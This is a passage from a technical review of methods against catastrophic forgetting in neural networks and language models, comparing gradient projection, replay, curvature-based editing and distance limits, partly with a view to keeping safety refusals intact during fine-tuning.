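Curvature is also unlikely to be the main cause of that failure. Hess and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and A-GEM was never more than 0.3 points better than unprotected training. If curvature were the main cause, A-GEM should have gained a clear advantage at the lowest rate, where the linear terms matter more. Its reference gradients were fresh, so staleness is not a good explanation either, although momentum could have carried over some older gradients. The remaining possible causes are the averaging over old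 tasks and the small random batches that represent them.

The method in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) extends ordinary replay by storing the model's original logits with each example and penalizing later changes to them. In Hess and colleagues' tests, it reached 59.7% on Domain CIFAR-100 and 87.3% on rotated MNIST at its best learning rates, while A-GEM's best results were 37.2% and 71.1%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because this method also trained on randomly cropped and flipped images and A-GEM did not.

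In Hu and colleagues' 16-domain language sequence, replay also beat the two standard projection methods, though not their own.

### The stability gap

Scores measured at the end of each task can miss large temporary losses. In 2023, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars found that accuracy on old tasks often drops sharply just after a model switches to a new task, then partly or fully recovers. They called this drop the stability gap. The temporary loss could matter as much as the final score to a developer who stops training early or deploys a model while it is still training.

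Hess and colleagues tested old tasks after every training step and recorded the lowest accuracy on each. The table shows the average of these lows on rotated MNIST, and then the average final accuracy. Every run trained for 2,000 steps per task.

| Learning rate | GEM, lowest | GEM, final | A-GEM, lowest | A-GEM, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 91.8% | 33.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.9% | 92.4% | 39.5% | 71.1% |
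| 0.001 | 84.6% | 90.8% | 47.7% | 65.4% |

At a learning rate of 0.1, GEM and replay finished with almost the same accuracy, but GEM's lowest accuracy during the run was 43.6%, compared with 83.1% for replay. The two methods would look equally safe from their final scores alone.

Lowering the learning rate nearly doubled GEM's lowest accuracy and reduced its final accuracy by about one point. This is some of the clearest evidence in these benchmarks of damage from finite steps. At a task switch, the model has just learned the old task, so the gradient of the old loss is small and gives little indication that a step will raise that loss, while the new-task gradient is large. A few long steps can then raise the old loss through curvature. But the lower learning rate also shortened the total path, so the test does not isolate the effect of step length. A-GEM improved much less, which suggests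 its main problem was something other than step length.

### Combining replay with projection

Better replay does not eliminate the stability gap. Hess and colleagues observed the gap even with full replay, where the training loss includes all of the old data. The final parameters may work well for every task, but training can pass through parameters with high loss on the old tasks before reaching them.

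Gradient descent on the sum of an old and a new loss can temporarily raise the old loss, even when another path would keep it at zero. Suppose the old loss is ½(x − y)² and the new-task loss is 5(x − 1)². A model that starts at (0, 0) can reach (1, 1), where both losses are zero, by moving along the line x = y, where the old loss is always zero. Gradient descent on the sum doesn't follow this line, because the new-task loss depends only on x. With a learning rate of 0.01, x increases much faster than y at first, and the old loss rises to about 0.27 in about two dozen steps before falling back toward zero.

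Hess and colleagues proposed applying GEM's or A-GEM's projection to the gradient of the combined loss, so that replay determines which solution training reaches and projection improves the path to it. This works very well in the example. The first step moves x to 0.1 and raises the old loss to 0.005. After that, the projection makes x and y move together, and the old loss never rises further.

Hess and colleagues ran preregistered experiments on real benchmarks and found no consistent benefit from adding gradient projection to replay. Adding A-GEM's projection made almost no difference to either the lowest or the final accuracy.

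One reason may be that the projection was rarely active. On task t, their combined gradient gives the new task a weight of 1/t and the old tasks the rest. If h is the new-task gradient and g the replay gradient, the combined gradient conflicts with g only when

h·g < −(t − 1)‖g‖²

On the second task, A-GEM's rule changes a step only if the part of h that opposes g is longer than g, and by the fifth task that part must be more than four times as long as g. In the one-pass runs on Domain CIFAR-100, the rule never changed a step, so the combined method was identical to replay alone. Those runs also had no clear stability gap to remove.

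GEM's projection had larger effects, both good and bad. On rotated MNIST, it raised replay's lowest accuracy from 83.1% to 84.1% and its final accuracy from 91.9% to 93.7%. On Domain CIFAR-100, it halved final accuracy. Hess and colleagues traced much of the difference between GEM and A-GEM to a constant that GEM adds to the weights on its reference gradients. They had set this constant to 0.5, as in the original experiments. Larger values helped on rotated MNIST, but on Domain CIFAR-100 the collapse disappeared only when they reduced the constant below 0.05. Because of this constant, GEM's results with replay don't isolate the effect of orthogonality.

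## Do language models keep a behavior when the constraint is met at every step?

In language models, gradient projection has preserved nearly all of a behavior in some experiments and nearly none of it in others. Sun and colleagues used gradient projection to keep general abilities mostly intact during safety training. Ma and colleagues checked that every update met the constraint, but Mistral-7B still failed about 96% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

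### Protecting general abilities during safety training

Sun and colleagues reverse the roles in the refusal example. The new task is to refuse harmful requests, and the behavior to protect is everything else the model does well. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), has three steps:

1. Choose 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 examples of truthful answers.
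2. Every K training steps, compute the loss gradient on a batch from each set, and make the two gradients orthogonal to each other with the Gram–Schmidt procedure.
3. At each training step, remove the safety gradient's components along both directions (the equality rule).

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, first with supervised fine-tuning on refusals and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. With batches of 128, the first stage comes to about 234 steps and the second to about 78. K was 30 in the first stage and 5 in the second, so most steps used a slightly stale reference gradient.

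The table shows scores before safety training and after both stages. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety, and the other benchmarks measure abilities the developer wants to keep.

| Benchmark | Qwen, before | Qwen, no projection | Qwen, OGPSA | Llama, before | Llama, no projection | Llama, OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (resisting jailbreaks) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
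| WildChat (refusing toxic requests) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 | 22.9 | 26.9 | 28.0 |
| AdvGLUE (misleadingly altered text) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 |

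Projection most clearly helped instruction following. Qwen lost 12 points on IFEval without projection and almost nothing with it, while its safety scores were about the same either way. Llama also kept more of its abilities with projection, but it learned less about refusing toxic requests, so weaker safety training may explain part of its result. Qwen's MMLU score was lower with projection than without.

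Sun and colleagues summarize these results as an average gain, which rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen. This number is the mean of the relative changes on ten benchmarks, so a small change to a low score has a large effect on it. SimpleQA alone accounts for about 86% of Qwen's improvement, although Qwen's score on it rose by only 2.5 points. The individual benchmarks are much better evidence, and the researchers also advise relying on them.

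It is also unclear what projection preserved on SimpleQA. Safety training teaches a model to decline requests, and a model that declines a factual question gets no credit for knowing the answer, so the drop may reflect refusals rather than lost knowledge. Consistent with this explanation, when the researchers replaced both reference sets with 200 mathematics problems, the model still scored 3.44% on SimpleQA after supervised training, compared with 0.79% without projection. Mathematics problems contain few of the facts SimpleQA tests, but they train the model to answer.

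The choice of reference examples also mattered. In DPO, the helpful examples alone left SimpleQA at 1.94%, while the truthful ones alone brought it to 3.17%. Averaging both sets into one gradient gave 3.28% on SimpleQA but only 61.0% on IFEval. Keeping two separate directions gave 3.35% on SimpleQA and 63.4% on IFEval.

### Does refreshing the gradients help?

Sun and colleagues repeated Qwen's DPO training, without the supervised stage, at several refresh intervals.

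| Refresh interval | SimpleQA | StrongReject | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.33 | 44.8 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| No projection | 1.57 | 63.6 | 73.4 | 63.2 |
| 2 steps | 3.49 | 80.6 | 72.4 | 59.9 |
| 5 steps | 3.35 | 72.6 | 72.8 | 63.4 |
| 10 steps | 2.91 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 61.9 |
| Never refreshed | 1.50 | 65.1 | 74.9 | 60.8 |

On SimpleQA, projecting against the original gradients worked no better than not projecting at all, and refreshing the gradients more often gave higher scores. Stale gradients would produce this pattern. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so the scores correspond to 151, 145, 126 and 65 correct answers, from the most to the least frequent refreshing. The drop from 126 to 65 is far too large to be chance, but the two smaller drops might be.

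The other abilities don't follow the same order. The MMLU score was highest when the gradients were never refreshed. The IFEval score was lowest with the most frequent refreshing, even lower than without projection. But IFEval scores ranged from 61.2% to 64.3%, with no clear trend, when the researchers varied only the number of reference examples, between 50 and 200. Differences of two or three points on IFEval therefore mean little, and the paper has no error bars.

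In supervised training, SimpleQA scores were between 3.56% and 3.68% with a refresh every 5, 15 or 30 steps, but only 1.02% with no refresh. IFEval scores were between 61.9% and 64.1% with refreshing and 58.0% without it. Occasional refreshing was evidently enough in runs of this length.

These results may overstate the importance of staleness. In the published algorithm, each refresh draws a new batch of reference examples, so a run with more refreshes also uses more reference data. A projection that is never refreshed uses a single batch from each set. Recomputing the gradient on that same batch at each refresh would isolate the effect of staleness.

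The StrongReject column shows that the model resisted jailbreaks better when the projection was refreshed more often. This is surprising because projection can't speed up first-order progress on the new task. StrongReject measures performance on unfamiliar attacks rather than the training loss, so projection may have improved how well refusals generalized. The supervised runs showed no such improvement.

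### All constraints met, almost all answers lost

Ma and colleagues used a stricter test of whether a behavior survives. They found short prompts that each model answered correctly, such as requests to copy a string into a fixed pattern or translate two words into Spanish. They then trained each model to label film reviews with a code letter and checked whether it still gave exactly the same answers to those prompts.

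The first experiments applied the one-sided rule to the actual displacement, after Adam. They used 12 or 48 stored examples and refreshed the reference gradient every step or every eighth step. All 8,192 updates, across two models and eight runs per setting, met the constraint to within a small numerical tolerance. Of Mistral's 4,096 proposed updates, 2,815 conflicted with the reference gradient and had to be changed.

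With projection, Mistral kept between 3.8% and 4.35% of its 23 old answers, about one per run, compared with 3.26% without projection. Qwen2.5-7B kept all of its old answers with projection, but it also kept 99.3% without it, so its result provides little evidence about the method.

Projection slowed the rise in Mistral's loss but didn't preserve its answers. Using 48 stored examples and fresh gradients, projection reduced the average increase in loss over training from 0.74 to 0.29 on 50 other examples of old behavior.

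Stale gradients were part of the problem in some runs. In an earlier run that refreshed the stored gradient every eight steps, one update had a dot product of about 0.000000003 with the stored gradient but 0.113 with a fresh gradient on the same examples. All the updates in that run met the constraint, yet the model finished with none of its 23 answers correct. Staleness can't be the main explanation for the other runs, because refreshing the gradient at every step did not preserve the answers.

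The model's outputs show that the new task had taught it to answer almost everything, including old prompts, with a code letter. In a later set of runs with ordinary fine-tuning, 886 of 960 answers to old prompts began with a code letter. By step 64, one model had switched its answer to 101 + 13 from "114" to "B".

This makes the task unusually destructive. When Ma and colleagues trained Mistral on the same reviews but had it answer in full sentences, ordinary fine-tuning preserved 99.4% of answers on 120 newer test prompts, but only 47.8% on the original 23. The 4% figure is therefore a poor guide to fine-tuning in general, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that meeting the constraint is enough to preserve a behavior.

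### One constraint or four, before Adam or after

Ma and colleagues next varied two choices separately, using 48 stored examples, 12 each of factual questions, formatting, translation and arithmetic. They either projected against the average gradient of all 48 or imposed a separate constraint for each category. They also applied the projection either to the gradient before Adam or to the displacement after Adam. Every run lasted 128 steps and recomputed the stored examples' gradients at each step.

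The original test uses the 23 old prompts and checks the answer only up to the length of the correct one. The strict test uses 120 new prompts and requires the model to give the exact answer and then stop. Mistral scored 100% on both before training. The table gives averages over eight runs.

| Method | Original test | Strict test | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 5.43% | 3.65% | 92.40% |
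| Average constraint, before Adam | 97.83% | 54.58% | 92.00% |
| Average constraint, after Adam | 7.07% | 3.65% | 93.20% |
| Four constraints, before Adam | 96.74% | 77.40% | 89.01% |
| Four constraints, after Adam | 70.65% | 24.27% | 93.55% |
| Replay, 10% old examples | 97.83% | 73.96% | 93.80% |

Projecting after Adam lowered the original score by an average of 58 points compared with projecting before it (95% interval 48 to 69). On the strict test, the difference was 52 points (27 to 77). The researchers had seen the same contrast in an earlier study, where Mistral kept 84.2% of its answers with projection before Adam and 2.7% with projection after it, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance in one set of runs.

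Separate constraints raised the strict score by about 20 points whether they were applied before or after Adam, though the runs varied widely. On the original test, they made a large difference only when applied after Adam, because the average constraint applied before Adam already scored close to the maximum. Their lower new-task accuracy before Adam is largely due to one run that reached only 61%.

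The final scores also leave out a severe temporary loss. With the average constraint before Adam, the original score had fallen to 29.89% by step 16 and was still only 36.96% at step 64, before recovering to 97.83%. A developer who stopped this run halfway would have concluded that the method had failed. Replay reached the same final score but was at 91.30% at step 16 and 95.11% at step 64.

### Why did controlling the real displacement do worse?

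Projecting after Adam should protect a behavior better than projecting before it, because only the former guarantees that the actual displacement meets the constraint. Saha and Roy found that it did with Atari games. The analysis by Hu and colleagues also predicts that Adam will partly undo a partial projection of its input.

A small experiment on a language model also gave the expected result. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on eight examples for 60 steps. They protected the top 99% of singular directions in each weight matrix, the input and output directions along which it acts most strongly. The loss on unrelated sentences rose by 13.0 without protection, by 0.72 when they projected the gradient, and by 0.13 when they projected Adam's output.

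But projecting both the gradient and Adam's output raised the loss by 3.28, even though none of the change entered the protected directions. Longer steps are a likely reason. Projecting the gradient removes nearly all of it, and Adam scales the very small entries that remain back up to a normal size. Projecting only Adam's output leaves the steps short. This comparison may therefore partly measure how far the model moved, not just where the projection took place.

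Ma and colleagues tested single steps to find the cause of their result. At five points in each of eight ordinary runs, they saved the complete training state and took one step under each of the four rules. With the average constraint, the loss on separate old examples fell by 0.012 when the constraint was applied before Adam and 0.015 when it was applied after. With four constraints, it fell by 0.018 before and 0.016 after. The differences between before and after are tiny and have opposite signs, so a single step doesn't reproduce the large effect seen over a whole run.

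The advantage of projecting before Adam must build up during training, but its cause remains unexplained. It may come from Adam's running averages or from the parameter values the model passes through. An older experiment with Pythia, a smaller language model, transferred running averages from a run with replay to a run without it, but the result was inconclusive.

Adam may turn the projected gradient into a step that lowers the protected loss. Suppose the reference gradient is (1, 1, 1) and the new-task gradient is (−9, 0, 0). Projection gives (−6, 3, 3), which is orthogonal to the reference gradient. On its first step, Adam scales all nonzero entries to the same size, so the displacement is proportional to (1, −1, −1). Its dot product with the reference gradient is negative, so the protected loss falls. If Adam is applied before projection, its step is along (1, 0, 0), and projection turns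 this into (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). This step is exactly orthogonal to the reference gradient, so it doesn't repair earlier damage.

The same thing could happen in a large model if the conflict is concentrated in a few parameters while the reference gradient is spread over many. Projection before Adam would then work somewhat like replay. The losses are consistent with this. With the average constraint, the loss on 50 old examples, averaged over training, was 0.16 below its starting value when projection came before Adam and 0.31 above it when projection came after. With four constraints, it was 0.31 below when projection came before Adam and 0.02 above when it came after.

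The single-step test doesn't rule out this explanation. Its runs had trained without projection, so about 90% of Adam's first moment still came from unprojected gradients. A better test would add up the dot products between the actual displacements and fresh reference gradients over a whole run. If the explanation is right, projection before Adam kept Mistral's answers because the resulting steps were not orthogonal.

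### A steady average can hide lost answers

The model's answers can change even if the protected loss never rises. One reason is that the stored examples may not represent the behavior, which is the probe mismatch in the four-term decomposition.

In one extreme case, a model trained with the average constraint before Adam finished with 91.3% on the original test but 0% on the strict test. The loss on the 50 old examples was below its starting value for most of training. The two tests differ in content and prompt format, so protection on one kind of prompt didn't carry over to the other. If a developer stores harmful requests in only one format, the model's refusals could similarly fail on requests in other formats.

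Choosing better examples may help. *Two to Tango* (2026) describes DualSelect, which selects reference examples that conflict with the new task and that the model is preserving poorly. This concentrates protection where the damage is happening, but DualSelect can choose only from examples the developer has collected.

Averaging the loss can also hide a change in behavior, even if the probe set contains exactly the prompts that matter. Suppose one stored answer has ten tokens, and training lowers the probability of its first token from 0.9 to 0.3 while raising the probability of a different first token, "B", to 0.6. If the other nine tokens stay equally likely given the correct beginning, the average loss per token on this answer rises by only 0.11. If the loss on another stored answer falls by the same amount, the overall average is unchanged, but the model now begins the first answer with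 "B" and never reaches the other nine tokens.

Mistral's errors often began at the first token. In three sample prompts that Ma and colleagues followed through one ordinary run, every wrong answer went wrong there. The protected loss gives that token no special weight, even though the rest of the answer depends on it.

The token-margin condition from the earlier section on stale gradients avoids this problem because it limits how far the logits can move at each token. Ma and colleagues prove by induction that this is enough to keep the answer the same. If the first token doesn't change, the model chooses the second token from the same context, so the same argument applies there, and so on until the answer ends. A single constraint on the average gradient doesn't enforce these limits at individual tokens.

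In the earlier example where the answer flipped even though every stored dot product was zero, the developer could have kept the answer correct by recomputing the gradient at each step, but only because the margin started at 0.5. If it had started at 0.1, the answer would have flipped on the sixth step even with recomputed gradients, because curvature alone shrinks the margin by 0.02 per step.

A developer can measure these margins before training. For a refusal, the most important margins are probably those at the first few tokens, where the model commits to refusing or complying. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an answer may well stay the same under larger changes than the condition allows. Ma and colleagues did not calculate whether the condition held in their language models.

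### Three tasks in a row

Ma and colleagues also trained one Mistral adapter on three tasks in sequence: news topics, film-review sentiment and data extraction into JSON, a structured text format. Each task took 32 steps. One method, Task-GEM, stored 32 examples from each earlier task and projected the gradient before passing it to Adam, with a separate constraint for each task. Another, OPLoRA, kept the adapter's changes out of the main singular directions of the original weights.

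The table shows accuracy immediately after each task and at the end of the sequence, averaged over two runs.

| Method | News, just learned | News, final | Sentiment, just learned | Sentiment, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 82.0% | 55.5% | 95.3% | 78.1% |
| Task-GEM | 82.0% | 68.8% | 95.3% | 77.3% |
| OPLoRA | 85.9% | 74.2% | 93.0% | 70.3% |
| Replay, 10% old examples | 82.0% | 81.3% | 93.8% | 92.2% |

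Task-GEM prevented about half of the forgetting on news and none of it on sentiment. Nearly all of its benefit on news came from one of the two runs, where it finished with 36 of 64 answers correct instead of 20. Projecting before Adam therefore does not guarantee the near-perfect retention seen on the original test.

OPLoRA met its constraint almost perfectly, with less than one part in 10 trillion of the weight change's squared size lying in the protected directions. The model still lost 23 points on sentiment. The protected directions came from the weights before training on any of the three tasks, so they didn't necessarily include what the model had just learned. This is a problem for a developer who adds refusals late in training and then protects directions measured in an earlier version of the model.

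The errors came from real loss of the learned task. Without protection, 83 of the 85 wrong answers on the two old tasks were valid labels. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because there were only two runs and 64 test questions per task.

### Why the two studies reached different results

The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect retention.

| | OGPSA experiments | First Mistral and Qwen experiments |
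|---|---|---|
| New task | Refusing harmful requests | Labeling reviews with code letters |
| Protected behavior | General abilities | Exact answers to short prompts |
| Steps | About 78 for DPO, 234 for supervised training | 128 |
| Trained parameters | The whole model | A small adapter |
| Projection | Gradient, equality rule | Adam's output, one-sided rule |
| Refresh interval | 5 or 30 steps | 1 or 8 steps |
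| Measure of success | Benchmark scores | The same answer as before |

The two experiments probably differ most in how much damage there was to prevent. Without projection, Qwen's safety training lowered MMLU by about one point and IFEval by 12, while Mistral's letter task wiped out nearly every old answer. A method that removes half of the pressure toward forgetting might look excellent on Qwen and useless on Mistral.

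The measures of success also differ. A model can keep its MMLU score while changing many individual answers if it gains about as many correct answers as it loses. Ma and colleagues selected prompts that the model had answered perfectly, so every change counted as a loss. Their test is closer to what a developer needs for refusals, where new refusals of some requests don't make up for complying with others.

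Where the projection takes place may also matter. Sun and colleagues project the gradient and do not name their optimizer, but they probably used a version of Adam, because their learning rate of 0.000001 would be extremely small for plain gradient descent. If so, OGPSA's projection is placed similarly to the one that worked for Mistral, and its success doesn't show that the actual steps were orthogonal to the reference gradients.

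Chavan and colleagues provide some evidence that constraining the actual update can preserve general abilities too. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on science problems for five passes. Ordinary training lowered the average score on general benchmarks by 30 to 40 points. When the projection covered 99% of singular directions, models with at least 8 billion parameters stayed within about one point of their original score. That constraint is far stricter than one based on one or four gradients. Refreshing the directions every ten steps lowered general ability by another three to five points, because each refresh protected the current weights instead of the original ones.

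Neither OGPSA nor the Mistral experiments with projection ran for more than a few hundred steps. Mistral failed soon enough for the failure to show up, but drift that builds up slowly over thousands of steps would hardly have shown in either study, so OGPSA's good results don't rule it out.

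## What limits the drift that projection leaves, and at what cost?

Projection can stop a step from raising the protected loss to first order, but it can't reverse an earlier rise. Reversing one requires a step against the reference gradient, and the equality rule removes all movement along that gradient, in both directions. The one-sided rule allows such a step, but only if the new task's update already has a component in that direction. A developer who wants to bring the loss back down therefore needs something besides projection.

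### Replay as a restoring force

Replay adds the gradient of the old loss to the new-task gradient, so the step becomes −η(h + λg), where λ is the weight on the old examples. Ma and colleagues prove a condition under which this step lowers the protected loss. If the curvature is at most β, let

A = g·h + λ‖g‖²

The loss falls if A is positive and the learning rate η is below 2A/(β‖h + λg‖²). A is positive when the pull of the old examples outweighs the conflict with the new task. The limit on η keeps the step short enough that curvature doesn't cancel the decrease.

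In the valley example, g is (1, 2), h is (−3, −1) and η is 0.1, so A is positive when λ is greater than 1. At λ = 1, the replay step is (0.2, −0.1), the same as the projected step, and the loss rises from 3 to 3.024. At λ = 1.5, the step is (0.15, −0.2) and the loss falls to 2.83. Raising λ from 1 to 1.5 also halves the linear estimate of progress on the new task, from 0.5 to 0.25.

At a minimum of the protected loss, g is zero, so replay has no first-order effect until the model moves away. Along a direction with curvature κ, the replay gradient at distance d is κd. If the new task's gradient along that direction has a constant size h, it balances the weighted replay gradient λκd at d = h/(λκ), where the protected loss is h²/(2λ²κ) above its minimum. With h and λ both equal to 1, this excess loss is 0.5 for a curvature of 1 and 0.005 for a curvature of 100. The balance point doesn't depend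 on the number of steps, whereas the drift under projection can keep growing as training continues.

The condition assumes that the stored examples give the true gradient of the protected loss. If their gradient differs from the true one by a vector e, replay still helps to first order as long as e is shorter than g. The proof also holds under a fixed rescaling of the gradients, but Adam's rescaling changes during training, so Ma and colleagues don't treat the result as a guarantee for AdamW.

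Their measurements fit a restoring force. When Mistral learned to label reviews with code letters, the finite-step remainder added 1.16 to the loss on the 12 tracked old examples under replay, compared with 0.33 under projection with fresh gradients. The linear terms under replay summed to −2.72, which more than offset this increase, so the loss fell by 1.56.

Ma and colleagues also varied when the old examples appeared, either spreading them over the whole run or confining them to the first or second half. Every run used the same 228 old examples in the same order, alongside 2,048 new ones, over 128 steps. The losses below are in nats per token, averaged over eight runs and measured every 16 steps.

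| Model | Old examples shown | Old answers kept | Average change in old loss during training | Largest rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Throughout | 98.4% | −0.55 | 0 |
| Mistral | First half | 96.7% | −0.58 | 0 |
| Mistral | Second half | 97.8% | +0.05 | 1.01 |
| Qwen | Throughout | 100% | −0.49 | 0 |
| Qwen | First half | 100% | −0.54 | 0 |
| Qwen | Second half | 100% | −0.24 | 0.03 |

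Late replay repaired almost all of Mistral's losses, but the model was much worse for part of the run, so spreading the examples out is safer if the developer might stop early. Early replay gave the lowest average loss, but three of its eight Mistral runs failed a broader set of retention checks at the end, while every run with replay throughout passed.

When only 42 old examples (2% of the new data) were replayed, Mistral kept 84.2% of its old answers, compared with 3.3% without protection. Increasing replay from 10% to 20% added only half a point.

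Replay can also harm behavior that the stored examples don't represent. When Mistral was trained to describe sentiment in full sentences, replay lowered its score on the strict test of old answers from 99.4% to 90.4%, and when it was trained to extract data, from 97.9% to 75.2%. Some of the drop came from answers that changed form but kept the right content. On one of the two sets of test prompts for extraction, 99.6% of answers still had the right content, but only 82.1% matched exactly.

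A developer without old data can have the original model generate text to replay. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that this eliminated forgetting in a toy sequence of tasks. In more realistic tests, penalizing changes in the model's output probabilities worked slightly better than ordinary training on the replayed text. To preserve refusals, a developer could replay the original model's answers to harmful requests.

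### Removing the directions of highest curvature

Replay lets the model enter sensitive directions and then pulls it back. Another approach keeps it out of them, which matters because ordinary training enters them far more than chance would predict. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that nearly 10% of the squared length of new-task updates lay in the 0.06% of directions where the old loss curved most. This happened even when the old task was image classification and the new one was text sentiment classification. The linear estimate captured little of the resulting forgetting and sometimes predicted an improvement.

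They trace the effect to the weights. Training on the old task leaves weight matrices with only a few strong directions. The old loss's curvature and the new task's gradients both depend on those matrices, so both concentrate in the same small subspace. Their proof covers deep networks without nonlinearities.

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, use the curvature directly when editing facts in a language model. If θ₀ is the original parameters and H the Hessian of the protected loss there, the aim is to

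minimize the new-task loss subject to (θ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ − θ₀) ≤ ε

This constraint applies to the total displacement, so taking many small steps doesn't get around it. CrispEdit approximates the constraint with a projection. It ranks the eigenvectors of H by curvature, removes the top ones that together account for a chosen share of the total curvature, often 70% or 90%, and projects every gradient onto the rest.

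The first of the method's two approximations replaces H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps only the curvature due to first-order changes in the outputs. For language models with the usual loss, this is the Fisher matrix. Ikram and colleagues justify the choice by measuring damage as the change in loss minus its linear estimate in terms of the outputs. This measure has zero gradient at θ₀ even if the model isn't at a minimum. However, it omits any first-order increase in the protected loss, which can occur when the loss still has a slope along a low-curvature direction and the model moves that way.

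The second approximation, K-FAC, makes the matrix small enough to store. For each layer, it keeps the average of aaᵀ, where a is the layer's input, and the average of ssᵀ, where s is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The estimated curvature along each eigenvector of the approximated matrix is the product of one eigenvalue from each average. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs two matrices of a million entries each instead of one with a trillion.

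AlphaEdit and Adam-NSCL restrict updates using only a layer's inputs, which Ikram and colleagues prove is at least as strict as CrispEdit's restriction. CrispEdit allows a layer's response to an old input to change if the final output barely depends on that change. But like OGD's stored gradients, the output gradient s goes out of date as the later layers train. Peng and colleagues instead use output gradients to add a second restriction to the one on inputs, and report 8.1% less forgetting and 5.9% better final performance than existing projection methods.

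The table shows results for 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, drawn from ZsRE, a collection of factual questions. The edited model wrote its answers freely, and another model graded them.

| Method | Edited facts answered correctly | IFEval | GSM8K | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 2.1% | 69.3% | 73.5% | |
| Fine-tuning without projection | 46.8% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 5 minutes |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6% | 29.6% | 39.5% | 29 minutes |
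| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 47.7% | 45.5% | 7 hours |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 67.9% | 76.0% | 4 minutes |

CrispEdit's time seems to exclude the one-time curvature estimate. Each ability test used only 200 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gaps between CrispEdit and the other three methods are much larger. The protected data came from Wikipedia, which suggests that protecting general text can help preserve quite different abilities. The method did worse on a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose IFEval score fell from 48.3% to 32.8%. Ikram and colleagues leave safety applications to future work, so they report no result for refusals.

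In a test on a small image classifier, the projector was recomputed whenever the parameters had changed by more than 25%. For language models, the curvature is computed once. A sequential version adds the curvature of new edits after every 100 edits, but doesn't remeasure the curvature on the original data.

An old curvature estimate can fail like an old gradient. In the curved valley, CrispEdit's rule would remove the update's y component and predict no damage from moving along x, but the loss would reach 8 at x = 2. If the curvature changes by at most τ per unit of distance, the quadratic estimate is off by at most τd³/6 at distance d. Refreshing the curvature estimate helps for the same reason as refreshing gradients more often. CrispEdit also passes its projected gradients to Adam, which can put back some of what the projection removed. Decoupled moment routing would not fully prevent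 this.

### Flatter starting points

The second-order term also shrinks if the model starts in a flatter region of the loss landscape. Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization to find such a region, which reduced forgetting in their 60-million-parameter models. Running it throughout pre-training roughly doubles the computation. Running it only in the last 10% of training, while the learning rate decays, adds about 10% to the computation and preserved much of the benefit.

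Watts and colleagues tested this less compute-intensive version on OLMo-2-1B, a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, by training it on another 50 billion. The model's average benchmark score was slightly lower than with the standard method (42.9 compared with 43.2), but it forgot less during later fine-tuning. At the same fine-tuning loss, forgetting was 31% lower after fine-tuning on MetaMath, 22% lower on StackMathQA (both mathematics datasets) and 35% lower on Tülu-3, an instruction dataset. Forgetting was no lower after fine-tuning on MusicPile, a music dataset, and they don't know why.

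Halving the curvature halves the drift bounds for both fresh and stale gradients, so starting where the loss is flatter should also help developers who use projection. Watts and colleagues did not test that combination, but they found that flatter pre-training added to the benefit of elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important parameters. Flatter pre-training may do less to preserve refusals, since it flattens only the pre-training loss. Developers who fine-tune someone else's model may not be able to use it.

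### Limits on the whole run

A distance limit restricts where training can end up, whatever path it takes. If the protected loss starts at a minimum and its curvature stays below β, then keeping the parameters within a distance R of the start keeps the rise below

½βR²

This holds for any number of steps and any optimizer, even with stale gradients. The developer can enforce the limit by moving the parameters back to the edge of the allowed region whenever a step takes them outside it. With low-rank adapters, the distance should be measured by the change in the full weight matrix. Ma and colleagues point out that doubling one adapter factor and halving the other leaves the model the same but changes the distance between the factors.

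A distance limit R is very restrictive on its own. In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 0.01, the sharp direction restricts R to 0.1, but R can be 10 if an exact projection removes that direction from every actual step. Projection and a distance limit therefore complement each other, although it is hard to estimate a large model's curvature well enough to choose R with confidence.

Rollback needs no estimate of curvature. The developer saves the model at intervals, tests the behavior on held-out examples, and returns to the last version that passed if performance drops too far. The thresholds could come from Ma and colleagues' retention checks, which allowed a rise of 0.20 in old loss and a fall of 10 percentage points in exact answers, overall and within each category of behavior. At the end of training, 84 of their 256 runs failed these checks. Ma and colleagues didn't roll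 any run back, so this only shows how often the rule would have applied at the final step.

A strict rule can also stop a run that would have recovered, as the Mistral run did when the projection came before Adam. A developer who cares only about the final model could test less often, but would risk wasting more training.

Testing gives only limited assurance that a model still refuses harmful requests. If a model refuses all of 100 randomly chosen harmful requests, its true failure rate on such requests could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 20 requests, it could be as high as 14%. Using the same test to choose the best of many saved models inflates the chosen model's score, so the developer should keep a second set of requests for the final check.

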